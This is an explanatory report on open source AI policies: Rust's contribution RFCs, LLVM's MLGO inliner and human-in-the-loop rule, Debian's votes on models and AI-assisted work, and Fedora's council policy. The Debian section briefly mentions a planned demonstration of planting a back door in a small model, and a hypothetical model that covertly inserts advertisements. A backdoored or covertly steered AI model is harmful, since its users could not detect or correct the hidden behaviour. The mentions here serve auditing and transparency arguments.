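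The contributor clarfonthey called this "spineless", arguing that AI-generated patches were uniquely easy to make and hard to review, and that a rule covering everything hid this problem. People also disagreed about how big the problem was. Matsakis had counted moderators acting on two to four pull requests a week, but others pointed out that this count left out bug reports, appeals and the time spent on suspicious cases.

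The draft's rule about effort would not have prevented a recent quarrel, as yaahc pointed out. A project member had used a model to help write a blog post about Rust, and many readers were angry when they noticed, but he and his colleagues had put many hours into the post. yaahc also feared that reviewers would be blamed whenever they wrongly dismissed something as careless, and that to protect themselves they would have to read all of it closely enough to prove it was bad.

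### RFC 3950: five prohibitions

On 17 April traviscross (2026), in *Add contribution policy for AI-generated work*, narrowed the proposal to AI. He tried to include only what project members already agreed on. The draft text, in the Rust Project's RFC repository (2026), defines work as AI-generated if a generative or agentic tool directly created it. Nobody could submit such work if they

- weren't "in the loop", meaning that they hadn't taken a meaningful part in the back and forth while the tool was creating it
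- hadn't checked it with care, "the way you would pack a parachute that you're about to wear"
- had no reason to believe they understood it (they could be wrong, but had to have worked out how it functions and why it is correct)
- couldn't explain that understanding to a reviewer.

The last of the five prohibitions was against passing a reviewer's questions to a model and sending its output straight back. Even a flawless patch would break the rules if its submitter had never read it.

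Reviewers could reject a contribution with a form letter instead of a detailed explanation. They didn't need to investigate whether the contributor had used AI, and contributors didn't need to disclose it. Moderators could ban someone from the project. Individual teams could add their own prohibitions.

### Objections in review

One reviewer, alice-i-cecile, considered the rules good advice but "nearly impossible" to enforce, and doubted that even experienced reviewers could reliably tell whether someone had taken care. Another commenter, clarfonthey, asked whether the third prohibition allowed contributors to be clueless as long as they didn't know it, and thought a better test would depend on the task. Someone chasing a bug that appears only on certain processors may have to guess, but someone who claims to have made code faster should have measurements.

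programmerjake found an accidental ban. Rust's developers sometimes copy a useful function from another open source library, and they can't have been in the loop when its author wrote it. traviscross conceded the point but wasn't sure how to word an exception.

The longest argument was over disclosure. traviscross quoted research in which people trusted others less for disclosing AI use, even when disclosure was mandatory and even when they used AI themselves. Nicholas Nethercote replied, much as Greg Maxwell had in Bitcoin's debate, that anyone caught hiding it would be trusted even less. alice-i-cecile answered much of the research by arguing that disclosure should lower trust in the contribution, while failing to disclose lowers trust in the person. alice-i-cecile also saw a security risk, because AI lets a near-stranger submit sophisticated patches, and without a disclosure rule moderators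 have less to act on when the person's story is inconsistent. traviscross responded to the point about trust but not the one about security.

He had closed both RFCs by 24 May, writing that he "wouldn't check a box" for them himself. He now thought the Code of Conduct should be Rust's only moderation policy, and he agreed that nobody could enforce his rules fairly enough. Some guesswork was tolerable when the result was a closed pull request, but not when moderators might ban people who had worked on the project for years. The moderators added a note that the decision was his own and not the leadership's. RFC 3950 never reached the sign-off stage, so no council member had to block it.

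### A policy for one repository

Jynn Nelson (jyn514, 2026) had opened a competing proposal, *Add an LLM policy for rust-lang/rust*, on the same day as RFC 3950. It covered only the main repository and didn't use the RFC process, because Nelson wanted "a living document" that teams could keep editing.

The rules quoted by DeVault (2026) barred comments on the proposal from mentioning the environmental or long-term social effects of language models, the copyright status of their output, or moral judgements about their users. The IETF's version of rough consensus would have required someone to answer such objections. Excluding them probably made agreement possible, since members were never going to settle the climate question in that thread, but their silence on it doesn't show that they were satisfied.

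The compiler, libraries, types, rustdoc and bootstrap teams ratified the policy, which Nelson (2026) announced in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* on 5 August. Ratification required a 30-person approval, which Nelson called a "nightmare". Changing a major rule now takes only two approvals from each of the five teams, if nobody registers a concern.

Under the Rust Project's *LLM Usage Policy*, people may use models however they like in private, including to review their own work. They may not post comments, documentation or compiler error messages that a model originally wrote, however much they edited them afterwards, though they can quote marked AI text alongside their own words. AI-written code is allowed as an experiment if the contributor discloses it and

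- a reviewer has agreed beforehand to look at it
- it is very unlikely to damage soundness, Rust's guarantee that safe code can't corrupt memory
- it comes with thorough tests, however hard they are to write
- the author and reviewer both commit to fully understanding it.

Project members are exempt from the soundness condition, but the policy strongly discourages them from using the exemption. The Rust Project's *Writing LLM-created code* also asks contributors not to use a model on issues marked as easy, because people are meant to write the code for those issues themselves. Kroah-Hartman gave a similar reason for his ban in the kernel's staging directory.

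Other teams can still choose their own policies. The rust-analyzer project, which makes a tool that analyzes Rust code for text editors, allows AI in its *AI POLICY* but asks contributors to disclose it and expects them to write their own comments. The language team hasn't ratified the stricter policy.

A third RFC, clarfonthey's number 3959, would extend the stopgap against low-effort AI contributions to every repository and add rules on other AI use. The draft in the Rust Project's repository describes condemnation of low-effort AI contributions as unanimous. The proposal was still open on 24 May, when the moderators locked the threads on the other two RFCs. In August Nelson still wanted a project-wide policy, and the council was considering a sub-team on AI whose rules would override those for the main repository.

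### Rules about conduct and rules about tools

The three texts treat the same contributions quite differently:

| Contribution | RFC 3936 (conduct) | RFC 3950 (careless AI use) | Main repository's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless patch written by hand | Forbidden | Not covered | Not covered |
| Flawless AI-written patch that its author never read | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| AI-written patch that its author understands but doesn't disclose | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
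| Unmarked AI-written pull request description that its author checked carefully | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |

A rule about conduct spares reviewers from finding out whether a model wrote the patch, but they must instead find out whether the contributor took care and understood it, which is no easier. They can ask questions, but that takes up the time the rule was supposed to save. The first row is the best argument for RFC 3936, but maintainers could already reject such patches, so the rule would have helped mainly by telling newcomers what to expect.

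RFC 3950 had the drawbacks of both approaches. It applied only to AI-generated work, but reviewers weren't supposed to check whether work was AI-generated. Someone who wrote a clumsy patch by hand could have received a form letter about AI that listed all five prohibitions without identifying the one they had broken.

Nelson planned a pull request form that asks whether a model wrote the code, and the main repository's policy requires the author to answer. If the author says yes, a reviewer can quickly check that someone agreed to review the pull request and that it has tests, and close it if not. An author who falsely says no has lied, which is the only offence the policy treats as a breach of the Code of Conduct.

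This partly answers traviscross's objection to banning people on guesswork. Moderators still have to establish that the author lied, and the policy warns them that "style is not evidence", because people writing in a second language and neurodivergent people are among the most likely to be wrongly accused. The Rust Project's guide for compiler reviewers still lets reviewers close a pull request that is "obviously" AI-written and undisclosed. That leaves some room for guesswork, but the penalty is a closed pull request, which traviscross considered tolerable.

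A rule about tools is easier to cite, but it excludes work that a conduct rule would accept. Pete LeVasseur preferred RFC 3950 because it didn't ban what members such as Matsakis were already doing successfully with AI. After the new policy came out, a participant in the forum thread *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy* asked whether it prohibited dictating code to speech recognition software that uses a model to correct misheard words, which some people need to enter text at all.

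The policy's limit on the total amount of AI-written code also depends on honest answers, because the teams can count only what contributors disclose. If more than half of the pull requests merged in six weeks are AI-written, the teams must stop merging new ones for at least ten days. But if contributors disclosed only half of their AI-written pull requests, the count could never exceed 50%, even if models wrote every pull request.

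## LLVM: a learned optimiser and a human-in-the-loop rule

LLVM, the compiler toolkit behind the C and C++ compiler Clang, has dealt with both a machine-learning component and a surge of AI-assisted contributions. Its developers accepted a trained model into the main repository within a year of the first proposal. Their policy on AI-assisted contributions came later and relies much more on maintainers' judgement.

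### Teaching a compiler to inline

Inlining replaces a call to a function with a copy of the function's code. Suppose a function prints a debug message only if its argument is true, and a program calls it with "false". Once the compiler has copied the code into the caller, it can detect that the message will never print and delete the copied code. But copying a long function into twenty places usually makes the program bigger.

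Each inlining decision changes the value of later ones, so a compiler can't find the best combination in a reasonable time. LLVM used a hand-written heuristic that estimated how much code would be left after inlining and compared that with a threshold, which developers had tuned for years.

In April 2020 Mircea Trofin of Google proposed letting a neural network decide instead, at first only for users who want the smallest possible program. *A practical mechanism for applying Machine Learning for optimization policies in LLVM* (Trofin, 2020) argued that people can maintain a heuristic only if it considers few properties of a program, while a trained model can combine many. Trofin conceded that a heuristic is easier to understand and needs no extra software. The project became known as MLGO (machine learning guided optimisation).

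The network receives 11 numbers about a call, such as how many constants it passes and how many other places call the same function. It answers yes or no. Trofin, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *MLGO*, describe how they trained it:

1. The network learns to imitate the old heuristic, which gives it a reasonable start.
2. The compiler processes a sample of files, with some random variation in the network's decisions.
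3. The training program measures how many bytes inlining saved in each file (*R*) and subtracts what the heuristic saves on the same file (*B*).
4. It makes the network's decisions more likely where *R* − *B* is positive and less likely where it is negative.
5. After many rounds, engineers remove the random variation and freeze the network.

If the heuristic saves 5,000 bytes on a file and a trial run saves 5,400, *R* − *B* is 400, and training makes every decision in that run more likely, including the bad ones. Scoring each decision separately would be more precise, but the final machine code doesn't exist yet when the compiler inlines. The 2020 version used a second model to guess the size of that code. Later training methods didn't need the guesses, and the code that made them went unused in LLVM for a couple of years. Grossman (2025), in *[llvm] [MLGO] Delete InlineSizeEstimatorAnalysis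 (PR #167271)*, proposed removing it as a maintenance burden.

Whoever builds LLVM with the network runs a tool from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, that turns the frozen network into ordinary machine code, mostly multiplication and addition. This code becomes part of the compiler, so people who use the compiler don't need TensorFlow. The network made Clang 0.08% larger and added about 1% to compile time.

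### What reviewers asked for

Trofin had already addressed a likely objection about determinism. Developers expect a compiler to produce identical output from identical input, partly so that they can rebuild only what has changed. MLGO meets this expectation because it never trains while the compiler is in use, and a frozen network always produces the same output from the same input.

LLVM developer David Blaikie was more concerned about TensorFlow. In the review of the first patch, he wanted it to be optional, like the compression library zlib, which LLVM can use but doesn't need. He also disliked two versions of the same code that could never be compiled together, because developers would need separate builds to check that a change worked in both. Trofin (2020), in *[PATCH] D77752* replied "I like it!" and agreed to let users choose between the old heuristic and the model. His revision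 didn't fully satisfy Blaikie, who asked for a single interface with separate implementations behind it. LLVM ended up with an "advisor" that uses the old heuristic unless somebody selects the model.

Adrian Prantl of Apple asked whether the model would work on programs unlike those it was trained on. Trofin answered that the training set was about 25,000 pieces of Google's search software. Only about 20 of them also appeared in LLVM, and none came from SPEC2006, the standard set of test programs he had used. He called training a separate compiler for every program "the anti-goal", although Li (2020) pointed out that users could still do it.

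Owen Anderson asked how much time and data it would take to retrain the model. Trofin said one round took about 15 minutes of data collection on a few hundred processor threads and 30 minutes of training on one large machine. The training system still depended on Google's private software, so an outside reviewer couldn't have checked these figures. By 2021 Google had published training code and a demonstration on public code, which Trofin and colleagues say achieved similar results. The original training data stayed private, which would matter more to a project with rules about training-data freedom, such as Debian.

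### Smaller programs, with exceptions

Trofin's proposal reported programs 1.5–6% smaller than those built with LLVM's existing smallest-size setting. In the full figures he posted, one of LLVM's own tools shrank by 6.3%, but 6 of the 19 SPEC2006 programs grew, by up to 2.3%, and the set as a whole shrank by only 0.7%. Trofin acknowledged in the first patch that there was no formal guarantee of good performance, "just like with hand-written heuristics".

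By 2021 Trofin and colleagues had reduced code size by up to 7%. On Google's search software, their small network saved 4.95%. A deeper network, trained with a simpler but less efficient method, saved 5.94%, but its training took about 61 times as much computing, measured as parallel jobs multiplied by hours.

The same year, Brevdo, Li and colleagues (2021), in *[RFC] MLGO Regalloc*, applied the approach to register allocation, which decides which values to keep in the processor's fastest storage. Selected Google applications handled 0.3–1.5% more queries per second. LLVM's *Machine Learning* documentation still listed only these two uses in early 2026.

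Most people who download Clang have probably never run either model. Making TensorFlow optional spared developers who didn't want it, but also kept the feature out of ordinary releases. jacobhegna (2023), in *[mlgo] Add infrastructure to use EmitC-generated models for inlining*, wrote that none of the three existing ways to run a model suited a general Clang release, and proposed translating the network into ordinary C++ code.

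LLVM was still making that change in 2026. Ghiban (2026), in *[mlir] Add TOSA -> EmitC tests for MLGO mock models (PR #211833)*, posted tests in July for a newly enabled way to compile the models without an outside machine-learning library. The tests used mock models, and the real ones had not yet switched to the new method. In August, LLVM's build files offered both this method and TensorFlow's, but each build could use only one. In *mlgo AOT*, Trofin (posting as mtrofin) also suggested storing the network's weights (the numbers it learned) in a separate file. The generated code would then be short enough to inspect, and LLVM might be able to ship a "sufficiently good" model for everyone.

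### Limiting the damage a model can do

Trofin and colleagues gave up on making the model's decisions understandable to people. They stored the weights in a binary format because a reviewer would learn nothing from a line-by-line comparison of two versions.

Reviewers could accept this because the model chooses only between options that are both correct. Ordinary code handles everything that affects what the program does. If a programmer has marked a function "no inline", for example, LLVM skips it without running the model. When the model chooses inlining, the existing code performs it. A wrong choice should therefore make the program larger or slower without changing its results.

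Even correct decisions by the model can slow later stages of the compiler if they make the code much larger. LLVM sets a hard limit on how much the model's decisions may enlarge a file's code. If the model does badly on one file, engineers can go back to the old heuristic for that file and add the case to the training data.

The guarantee holds only if the rest of the compiler is correct. An unusual pattern of inlining can trigger a hidden bug in a later stage and produce a wrong program. But a change to the hand-written heuristic can do that too, so LLVM's normal testing was already meant to catch most of the problems the model could cause.

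This design only works when an ML component makes a decision with a safe set of answers and existing code can enforce them. A model that translates text has no such code, because its output is the product. Reviewers of MLGO also didn't need the staged acceptance that Python used for its riskiest features, since users could leave the model off.

### A machine-learning library for the kernel

In February 2026, Viacheslav Dubeyko of IBM proposed a general machine-learning library that any Linux kernel subsystem could use, in a set of four patches titled *[RFC PATCH v1 0/4] Machine Learning (ML) library in Linux kernel*. According to *An in-kernel machine-learning library*, a model could recommend a subsystem's settings or help work out its logic from data.

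Dubeyko (2026) acknowledged in *Machine Learning (ML) library in Linux kernel* that kernel code can't directly use the floating-point arithmetic that most models rely on. Linuxiac's *New Proposal Explores Machine Learning Assistance for Linux Kernel Behavior* describes a feedback loop in which the kernel would try a model's recommendations and report to software outside the kernel how well they worked. Those reports could help retrain the model. Human-written logic would remain the baseline, and the model would only advise.

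Corbet replied that he had looked for documentation, "but then I've always been known as an optimist". He thought it was more important to see a real user of the library. The patches came with a test driver, but no working part of the kernel depended on them.

Readers of LWN were also sceptical. In *Shouldn't this be in userspace?*, RazeLighter777 (2026) argued that ordinary programs could already collect most of this data and adjust the kernel through existing interfaces. RazeLighter777 also complained that the patches had no correctness tests. adobriyan disliked the patches too, but replied that they didn't do anything yet, so there was nothing to test.

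| | LLVM's learned inliner | Kernel ML library |
|---|---|---|
| What the model influences | One yes-or-no decision | Settings or logic of any subsystem that uses it |
| How to measure success | Size of the finished program | Depends on the subsystem |
| Result of bad advice | A larger or slower program | Unknown until someone proposes a use |
| Working example in the first proposal | Yes | Only a test driver |

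Dubeyko's promise that the model would only advise is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Bad advice about how much data to read ahead from a disk would waste some time, but bad advice about which memory to free could make a machine unusable. Reviewers can't set limits on a model's output until they know what it will be used to decide, so Corbet's request was reasonable even for an early draft. The patches were marked as experimental and posted for comment, not inclusion, and there is no sign that they have been merged into the kernel.

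### From learned weights to AI-written code

*Magellan* (2026), a more recent work on inlining, uses AI to write a new heuristic as source code, whereas MLGO uses a neural network. As with MLGO, the heuristic's choices don't affect whether the compiler's output is correct. Reviewers could read the code, at least in principle, but anyone submitting it to LLVM would be making an AI-assisted contribution.

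LLVM had no formal policy against worthless contributions until language models made them more common. According to the commit that adopted one, LLVM's *[docs] Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions (#154441)*, the volume of such contributions rose during 2025. Forum threads and meetings of LLVM's area teams and project council shaped the policy's text.

An earlier draft had the slogan "start small, no slop" and borrowed passages from a proposal by Fedora, a Linux distribution. The draft advised newcomers to add no more than about 150 lines of code at a time, not counting tests. *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy* explains that the limit was meant to be an objective standard but concedes that the number was "completely arbitrary". The adopted policy replaces the number with an instruction to newcomers to start with small contributions they can fully understand. This better describes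 what reviewers want, but a script can't check it as it could a line count.

### The human-in-the-loop rule

LLVM's AI Tool Use Policy lets contributors use any tool they like as long as there is a "human in the loop". That person must read and review everything a model generated before asking anyone else to review it. They count as the author and must be able to answer questions about the work. The policy covers code, design proposals, bug reports and review comments.

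LLVM also asks contributors to label work that contains a substantial amount of AI-generated content, for example with an "Assisted-by" tag like the one in the Linux kernel's 2026 guide to AI assistants. The label is meant only to help reviewers, not to track which code a model wrote, so missing labels matter less to LLVM than they did to the kernel developers who hoped to search the tags later.

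The policy bans agents that act in LLVM's online spaces without human approval. Review bots may not post comments unless a person has checked them, although developers can opt in to a tool that keeps a person involved. A bot like Sashiko therefore could not publish its findings on LLVM patches the way it does on kernel patches. *LLVM Considering An AI Tool Policy* reported that, a week after the human-in-the-loop draft appeared, somebody proposed an AI bot to repair one of LLVM's build systems. The adopted policy would require a person to approve the bot's repairs before it could submit them.

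LLVM bans the use of AI tools on tasks labelled "good first issue", even by experienced contributors who check every line. These tasks are rarely urgent, and LLVM keeps them so that newcomers can learn the code, much as Greg Kroah-Hartman does with the Linux kernel's staging directory. The LLVM 23.1.0 documentation still included the ban.

LLVM's policy requires contributors to make sure they have the right to submit their code, and it states that regenerating copyrighted material with an AI tool doesn't remove the copyright. This seems to rule out rewrites like the chardet one that worried Python's developers.

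### When a contribution costs too much

The "golden rule" in LLVM's policy is that a contribution should be worth more to the project than the time maintainers spend reviewing it. The policy calls contributions that fail this test "extractive", a term from Nadia Eghbal's book *Working in Public*.

Maintainers used to review many patches that took more time to review than they saved, because posting a patch was a sign that someone might become a regular contributor. Suppose, for illustration, that a review takes two hours and the patch itself saves the project half an hour. If one newcomer in ten stays and eventually contributes 100 hours of work, the average return is 10.5 hours, and the review is worth doing. If models make patches so easy to post that only one sender in a hundred stays, the return falls to 1.5 hours and the project loses time. The patch is equally good in both cases, so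 reviewers can't apply the golden rule by looking only at the code.

A maintainer who thinks a pull request breaks the policy pastes in a standard reply asking the contributor to explain why the change is worth reviewing. The contributor can then make it smaller, simpler or more useful. Maintainers can also add an "extractive" label to warn other reviewers, and if the contributor doesn't improve the work enough, they should ask moderators to lock the conversation. According to the policy, nobody can weigh these factors objectively, and the decision is up to the maintainers. They don't have to prove that a model wrote anything, so a newcomer with an awkward hand-written patch could get the same reply about "tool-generated content".

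Some developers thought the policy was too lenient. DEVCLASS quoted one who wrote that an overly permissive policy "betrays the duty of care we have to our users". This objection is serious for a compiler because a single bug can break programs whose authors have never heard of LLVM. MLGO's designers kept their model away from the code that has to be correct, but a contributor may use a language model to write that code, with only reviewers and tests to catch mistakes.

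As an example of a worthwhile contribution, the policy gives a pull request that includes a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether an optimisation preserves a program's meaning. A reviewer can rely on such a proof without trusting the contributor or the model, but there are many kinds of compiler change that Alive2 cannot check.

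## Debian and Fedora: shipping models and AI features

Most people get the Linux kernel, Python or LLVM from a distribution such as Debian or Fedora rather than directly from the projects that write them. A distribution collects software from thousands of outside projects (its "upstreams"), packages it and delivers it to users. It can leave out a program that its authors have released. Debian and Fedora have therefore had to decide how to handle trained models made by other people, as well as AI-assisted contributions from their own volunteers.

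### What counts as a model's source code

Only the "main" area of the archive is officially part of Debian. Software in main must meet the Debian Free Software Guidelines (DFSG), Debian's definition of free software. The guidelines require that the software come with source code and that anyone be free to change and redistribute it. Debian also runs a "non-free" area for software that it may legally distribute but that doesn't meet the guidelines. The Debian Handbook calls this area an added service to users. A third area, "contrib", holds free programs that depend on something outside main.

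For an ordinary program, the source code is what the programmer wrote and the binary is what a compiler made from it. In doubtful cases, Debian's developers ask which form of the program a person would prefer to modify. A model's weights are harder to classify. People can modify a model by training it further, but its developers produced the weights by running a training program on data. If the weights are like a binary, the data is part of the source, and a model without its data can't go into main.

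Debian's developers have long known about this problem. In *legal questions regarding machine learning models* (2009), Mathieu Blondel asked whether he could package a model without its training data. Michael Poole answered that many free licences would allow it but that the DFSG required the source. By then Debian had been shipping gnubg, a backgammon program that plays with a neural network, for eight years. Pappacoda told a conference in *Why you cannot “apt install” an LLM (yet)* (2025) that "nobody cared" about gnubg's weights for more than 20 years, until language models made people reconsider them.

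### Mo Zhou's "toxic candy"

The Debian developer Mo Zhou drafted a policy on such models in May 2019. Zhou (2019), in *Bits from /me*, defined three classes, and *Preparing* (2019) added a fourth two months later:

- **Free:** the model has a free licence, the training program is complete, and anyone can get the training data, which is also under a free licence.
- **ToxicCandy:** the model has a free licence, but its training data is hidden.
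- **Sourceless:** the model would otherwise be ToxicCandy, but it causes no serious problem even if it misbehaves.
- **Non-free:** the model's own terms don't meet the guidelines.

Howdy, a program that logs people in by recognising their face, depends on models released under CC0, which gives up nearly all copyright. Zhou classed these models as ToxicCandy, although their licence would be enough to get them into main if models were treated like pictures or songs. He argued in *Rethink about who we (Debian) are in rapid dev cycle* (2022) that people can't learn much from a model without its training data, whereas they can study a song by listening to it.

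Zhou's first draft also asked developers to discuss a package on the main mailing list first if it used a model for a critical task, such as running spoken commands, moving a robot arm or logging someone in by their face. His reason was that attackers can disrupt or even control a neural network's output by making small, deliberate changes to its input. Howdy would have needed this discussion even if its training data had been public.

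The policy never became official, and there is little sign that packagers used it. The maintainer of the Opus audio codec tried to follow it in March 2024, when Opus had just gained a machine-learning model. IOhannes searched Debian's code for other packages with the policy's build rules for retraining a model or fetching its data, and found none (*ML-policy in action?*, 2024). The datasets for Opus were all free but totaled about 80 GB, while the largest package in Debian is about 1 GB, according to Pappacoda. Zhou had predicted in 2022 that the policy would serve more as a warning than as practical guidance.

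A model can also move from one class to another. In 2021 a developer asked in *RNNoise's model and DFSG* whether main could include the model from RNNoise, a library that removes background noise, since it wasn't completely open. Several packages already contained it. Wise (2024) reported in *Debian & libre machine learning models?* that by April 2024 RNNoise's authors had published freely licensed training code and data. Models can move in the other direction too. Gard (2021), in *Clarification regarding "complete training program" in ML policy draft*, described a model whose training code was complete when published but needed repairs five years later because the software it relied on had changed.

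### The 2025 resolution on models

In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source, was about to publish a definition of open source AI that required developers to describe their training data but not to release it. Zhou (2024), in *Concerns regarding the "Open Source AI Definition" 1.0-RC2*, objected that if a model released without its training data started inserting advertisements into its answers, only the company that made it could find the cause and fix it. He summed up his view as "No data, no trust. No data, no security. No data, no freedom". He also suggested a Debian general resolution, so that the team that admits new packages wouldn't have to judge each model separately.

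He formally proposed one in April 2025. Under Proposal A in Debian's *General Resolution* (2025), a model with a free licence but without its original training data or program could not go into main. The proposal left open whether it could go into non-free. According to its appendix, almost no useful existing model would qualify for main, but Debian users could still download models from elsewhere, as many people already did.

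Two developers drafted alternatives. Sam Hartman's, quoted by Mahinovs (2025), in *Proposal Alternative*, would have accepted a model without its original data if users could modify it in the same way as its developers did. Mahinovs (2025), in *Draft*, argued that the real source was a full description of the data, and that the data itself was only an intermediate product. The three options differ most when the data is missing:

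| What comes with the weights | Proposal A | Hartman | Mahinovs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free training data and the training program | Main | Main | Main |
| A full description of the data, but no data | Not main | Main, if the developers have no better way to modify the model themselves | Main, if people can afford to retrain the model or can modify it directly |
| Tools for further training, but no information about the data | Not main | Main in some cases, if the developers also work this way | Not main |

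Hartman's option is probably closest to how people work with large models, which they mostly adapt by further training. But a packager would have to find out whether the developers were withholding something better to work from.

The first objection to Proposal A came from the developer Ansgar, who warned that it would probably force out software Debian already shipped, including Tesseract, which turns scanned pages into text, and the image recognition library OpenCV, and possibly some text-to-speech programs. Urlichs (2025) replied in *Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* that Debian could move the programs to contrib and their models to non-free. Users could still install them, but they would no longer be part of Debian proper.

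The second argument concerned spam filters. Hartman thought he should be able to train a filter on his own mail and distribute it as free software. Ansgar pointed out that neither spam nor ordinary mail comes with a licence, so a rule requiring free training data would exclude even a simple filter. Russ Allbery, who used to maintain gnubg, accepted that result. Allbery (2025) wrote in *Non-LLM example where we do not in practice use original training data* that such a filter was useful but not free software, and that Debian didn't have to distribute everything. He didn't consider Debian's own mailing list archives free software either.

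Hartman suggested that if he had deleted the mail, the filter might count as the source, because nothing better would exist. Debian had made exceptions before for documents whose source was lost. Allbery didn't want to extend them to people who delete their data on purpose. This seems right, since Debian would then be treating a developer who destroys the data better than one who keeps it private.

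Allbery thought treating data as source code was the simplest and most consistent approach, but he doubted that it was practical. In *Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*, he pointed out that retraining a model can be expensive and may not reproduce the original weights. Without retraining, though, nobody knows whether the published data is the real source. The data is also often huge, and few people want it. Allbery had often patched gnubg's ordinary code but had never thought of changing its training data. In some cases, the upstream developers may have thrown the data away.

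Another developer had found gnubg's training program and data, but the data had no stated licence. Copyright may not cover records of backgammon games, but somebody at Debian would still have to decide that for each dataset.

By May, Allbery had concluded that Debian had been accepting models without really checking them against its own guidelines. He thought Proposal A would bring the project closer to its principles, but nobody had a list of the affected packages or a plan for them, and Debian was preparing a major release. He recalled that earlier changes to licensing practice had taken several more votes to sort out.

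Zhou (2025) withdrew the proposal on 8 May, before any vote, writing in *withdrawing Proposal A* that the community was "underprepared". He planned to scan the whole archive for likely models, including any text-based data file with more than 1,000 numbers, and have people check the results. He also wanted to plant a back door in a small model, using only a Raspberry Pi (a cheap hobby computer) and software from main. He would then ask those who considered weights an adequate source to remove the back door by editing the weights. In *Withdrawing my option*, Hartman (2025) withdrew his alternative the same day to avoid an accidental vote.

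Proposal A had eight official supporters and no vetoes, but it failed because its author agreed with critics who mostly shared his aims. Without a decision, the models already in main stayed there, which continued the practice that Allbery thought was against the guidelines.

### The 2026 vote on AI-assisted contributions

Debian next debated whether to allow AI-assisted contributions. In *General Resolution on AI-Assisted Contributions*, Nussbaum (2026) circulated a draft in February that would have allowed them. Thorsten Glaser answered with a proposal from the year before that would have kept code written with the help of a non-free model out of main. According to a reply in *GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions* (2026), Glaser's proposal would have banned the Linux kernel, Python, LLVM and everything that depends on them.

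Formal discussion began on 23 July, and developers voted from 15 to 28 August. They ranked eight proposals and "None of the above". Under Debian's voting method, the option that beats every other one in a head-to-head count normally wins. The table is based on Debian's *General Resolution* (2026). In each pair, votes for the option come first.

| Option | Disclosure of AI use | Against "None of the above" | Against the winner |
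|---|---|---|---|
| Ban AI-assisted work in the Social Contract, Debian's founding promise to users | Not applicable | 144–257 | 115–287 |
| Reject AI as far as practical | Required | 176–230 | 127–272 |
| Ban AI output but allow AI for research and analysis | Not applicable | 213–192 | 139–251 |
| Discourage AI on climate grounds | Appreciated | 225–176 | 154–244 |
| Accept AI in Debian's own work | Expected | 259–146 | 115–232 |
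| Discourage AI but leave it to contributors | Encouraged | 276–133 | 130–210 |
| Allow AI under conditions (Nussbaum) | Expected | 267–139 | 148–203 |
| **Responsible use (Marc Haber), the winner** | Encouraged | 281–126 | |

The ban in the Social Contract needed three votes in favour for every vote against, but it didn't get a simple majority. The narrower ban on AI output did get a simple majority. If it had been the only proposal and people had voted the same way, Debian would now have a rule much like QEMU's. It lost because most voters preferred a more permissive option, and Debian's procedure lets any developer with enough supporters add an option to the ballot.

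Under Haber's text, Debian neither endorses nor prohibits AI tools. Contributors have to understand, review and test what they submit, and should discuss bulk changes beforehand. They may not give confidential material, such as unpublished security bugs, to an outside AI service without permission. The text leaves open who owns the copyright in a model's output. Nussbaum's conditions were similar, except that he expected contributors to disclose substantial AI use. Voters preferred Haber's version by 55 votes, though perhaps not because of this difference.

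Debian counted 425 votes from 1,045 eligible developers, a turnout of about 41%. The result has a clearer mandate than a mailing list discussion could give it, but it changed little for reviewers. Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* notes that Debian "added no new gate" and still relies on people to read the changes.

Even the strictest options on the August ballot exempted upstream code. Debian can keep AI out of its packaging scripts and translations, but most of the software it ships comes from other projects, which set their own rules. The vote also didn't settle the question about models that Zhou raised in 2025.

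### Fedora's council

At Fedora, which Red Hat sponsors, a council decided the policy on AI-assisted contributions without a general vote. Its first draft, published in September 2025 in the Fedora Community Blog's *Council Policy Proposal*, encouraged people to use AI assistants. *How to check copyright?* (jzb, 2025) notes that the second draft, which followed complaints, was more neutral and stressed responsibility.

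The draft also stated that AI "should not" make the final decision on whether to accept a contribution. One commenter in *Council Policy Proposal*, on Fedora's forum, wanted "must not", arguing that people would treat "should not" as advice and ignore it. The commenter also found the disclosure wording evasive and wanted Fedora either to admit that disclosure was optional or to require it, with penalties up to the loss of packaging rights.

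The draft would also have required AI features in Fedora to be opt-in, or off until the user turns them on. Critics objected that it didn't define "AI". An assistant that sends a user's documents to a company's server would clearly count, but text recognition and noise removal also use trained models and can run on the user's computer. A broad reading would have required Fedora to switch off by default features that hardly anyone worries about, while a narrow one would have let developers avoid the rule by not calling a feature AI. A rule about sending data off the computer would have been easier to apply, though it wouldn't have covered a local model that makes harmful mistakes.

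The council agreed on a policy at its meeting on 22 October, according to Fedora (2025). Many of the critics' points had made it into the final text:

| Subject | Draft | Final policy |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI | Encouraged | Allowed |
| Responsibility | The contributor is fully accountable | The same, as a "MUST" |
| Disclosure | No clear duty | Required when a significant part comes from a tool "without changes" |
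| Decisions on contributions | AI "should not" decide | AI "MUST NOT" be the "sole or final arbiter" |
| AI features for users | Opt-in | Not covered |

LWN's *Fedora Council approves AI-assisted contributions policy* (2025) singled out Fedora's disclosure rule as new. The rule is stricter than Debian's but easy to avoid, because a contributor who edits the AI output a little can argue that it is no longer unchanged. *AI-Assisted Contributions Policy* (Brooks, 2025) refers to "large language models (LLMs) or other generative AI tools", which answers part of the complaint about definitions.

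The ban on AI decisions in Fedora's *AI-Assisted Contributions Policy* uses a stronger verb than the draft did, but it covers only "substantive or subjective" judgements, so automatic tests and spam filters can still reject a contribution. The policy also forbids any use of AI to evaluate a person's standing in the community, for example in funding or conduct cases. The person who authorises an automated system remains accountable for what it accepts. A reviewer who approves everything a model recommends would probably still comply, because the policy can't ensure that reviewers think about the decisions it requires them to make.

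Fedora's council left large-scale AI initiatives for separate discussion. It finished in about a month, while Debian took six months from Nussbaum's draft to the vote. Neither project has published figures on how many contributors disclose AI use.

Fedora had already discussed shipping models, and its approach was much simpler than Debian's. Volunteers packaging PyTorch, a machine-learning library, asked Fedora's engineering committee whether they could include trained weights. The answer in kaitlynabdo's ticket, *Packaging Weights/Pre-trained models for PyTorch*, was that weights are content, like images or game data, and need only an acceptable licence. Fedora has rejected the licence for Meta's LLaMA model. Howdy's models would easily meet the licence requirement, although Zhou's policy classed them as ToxicCandy.

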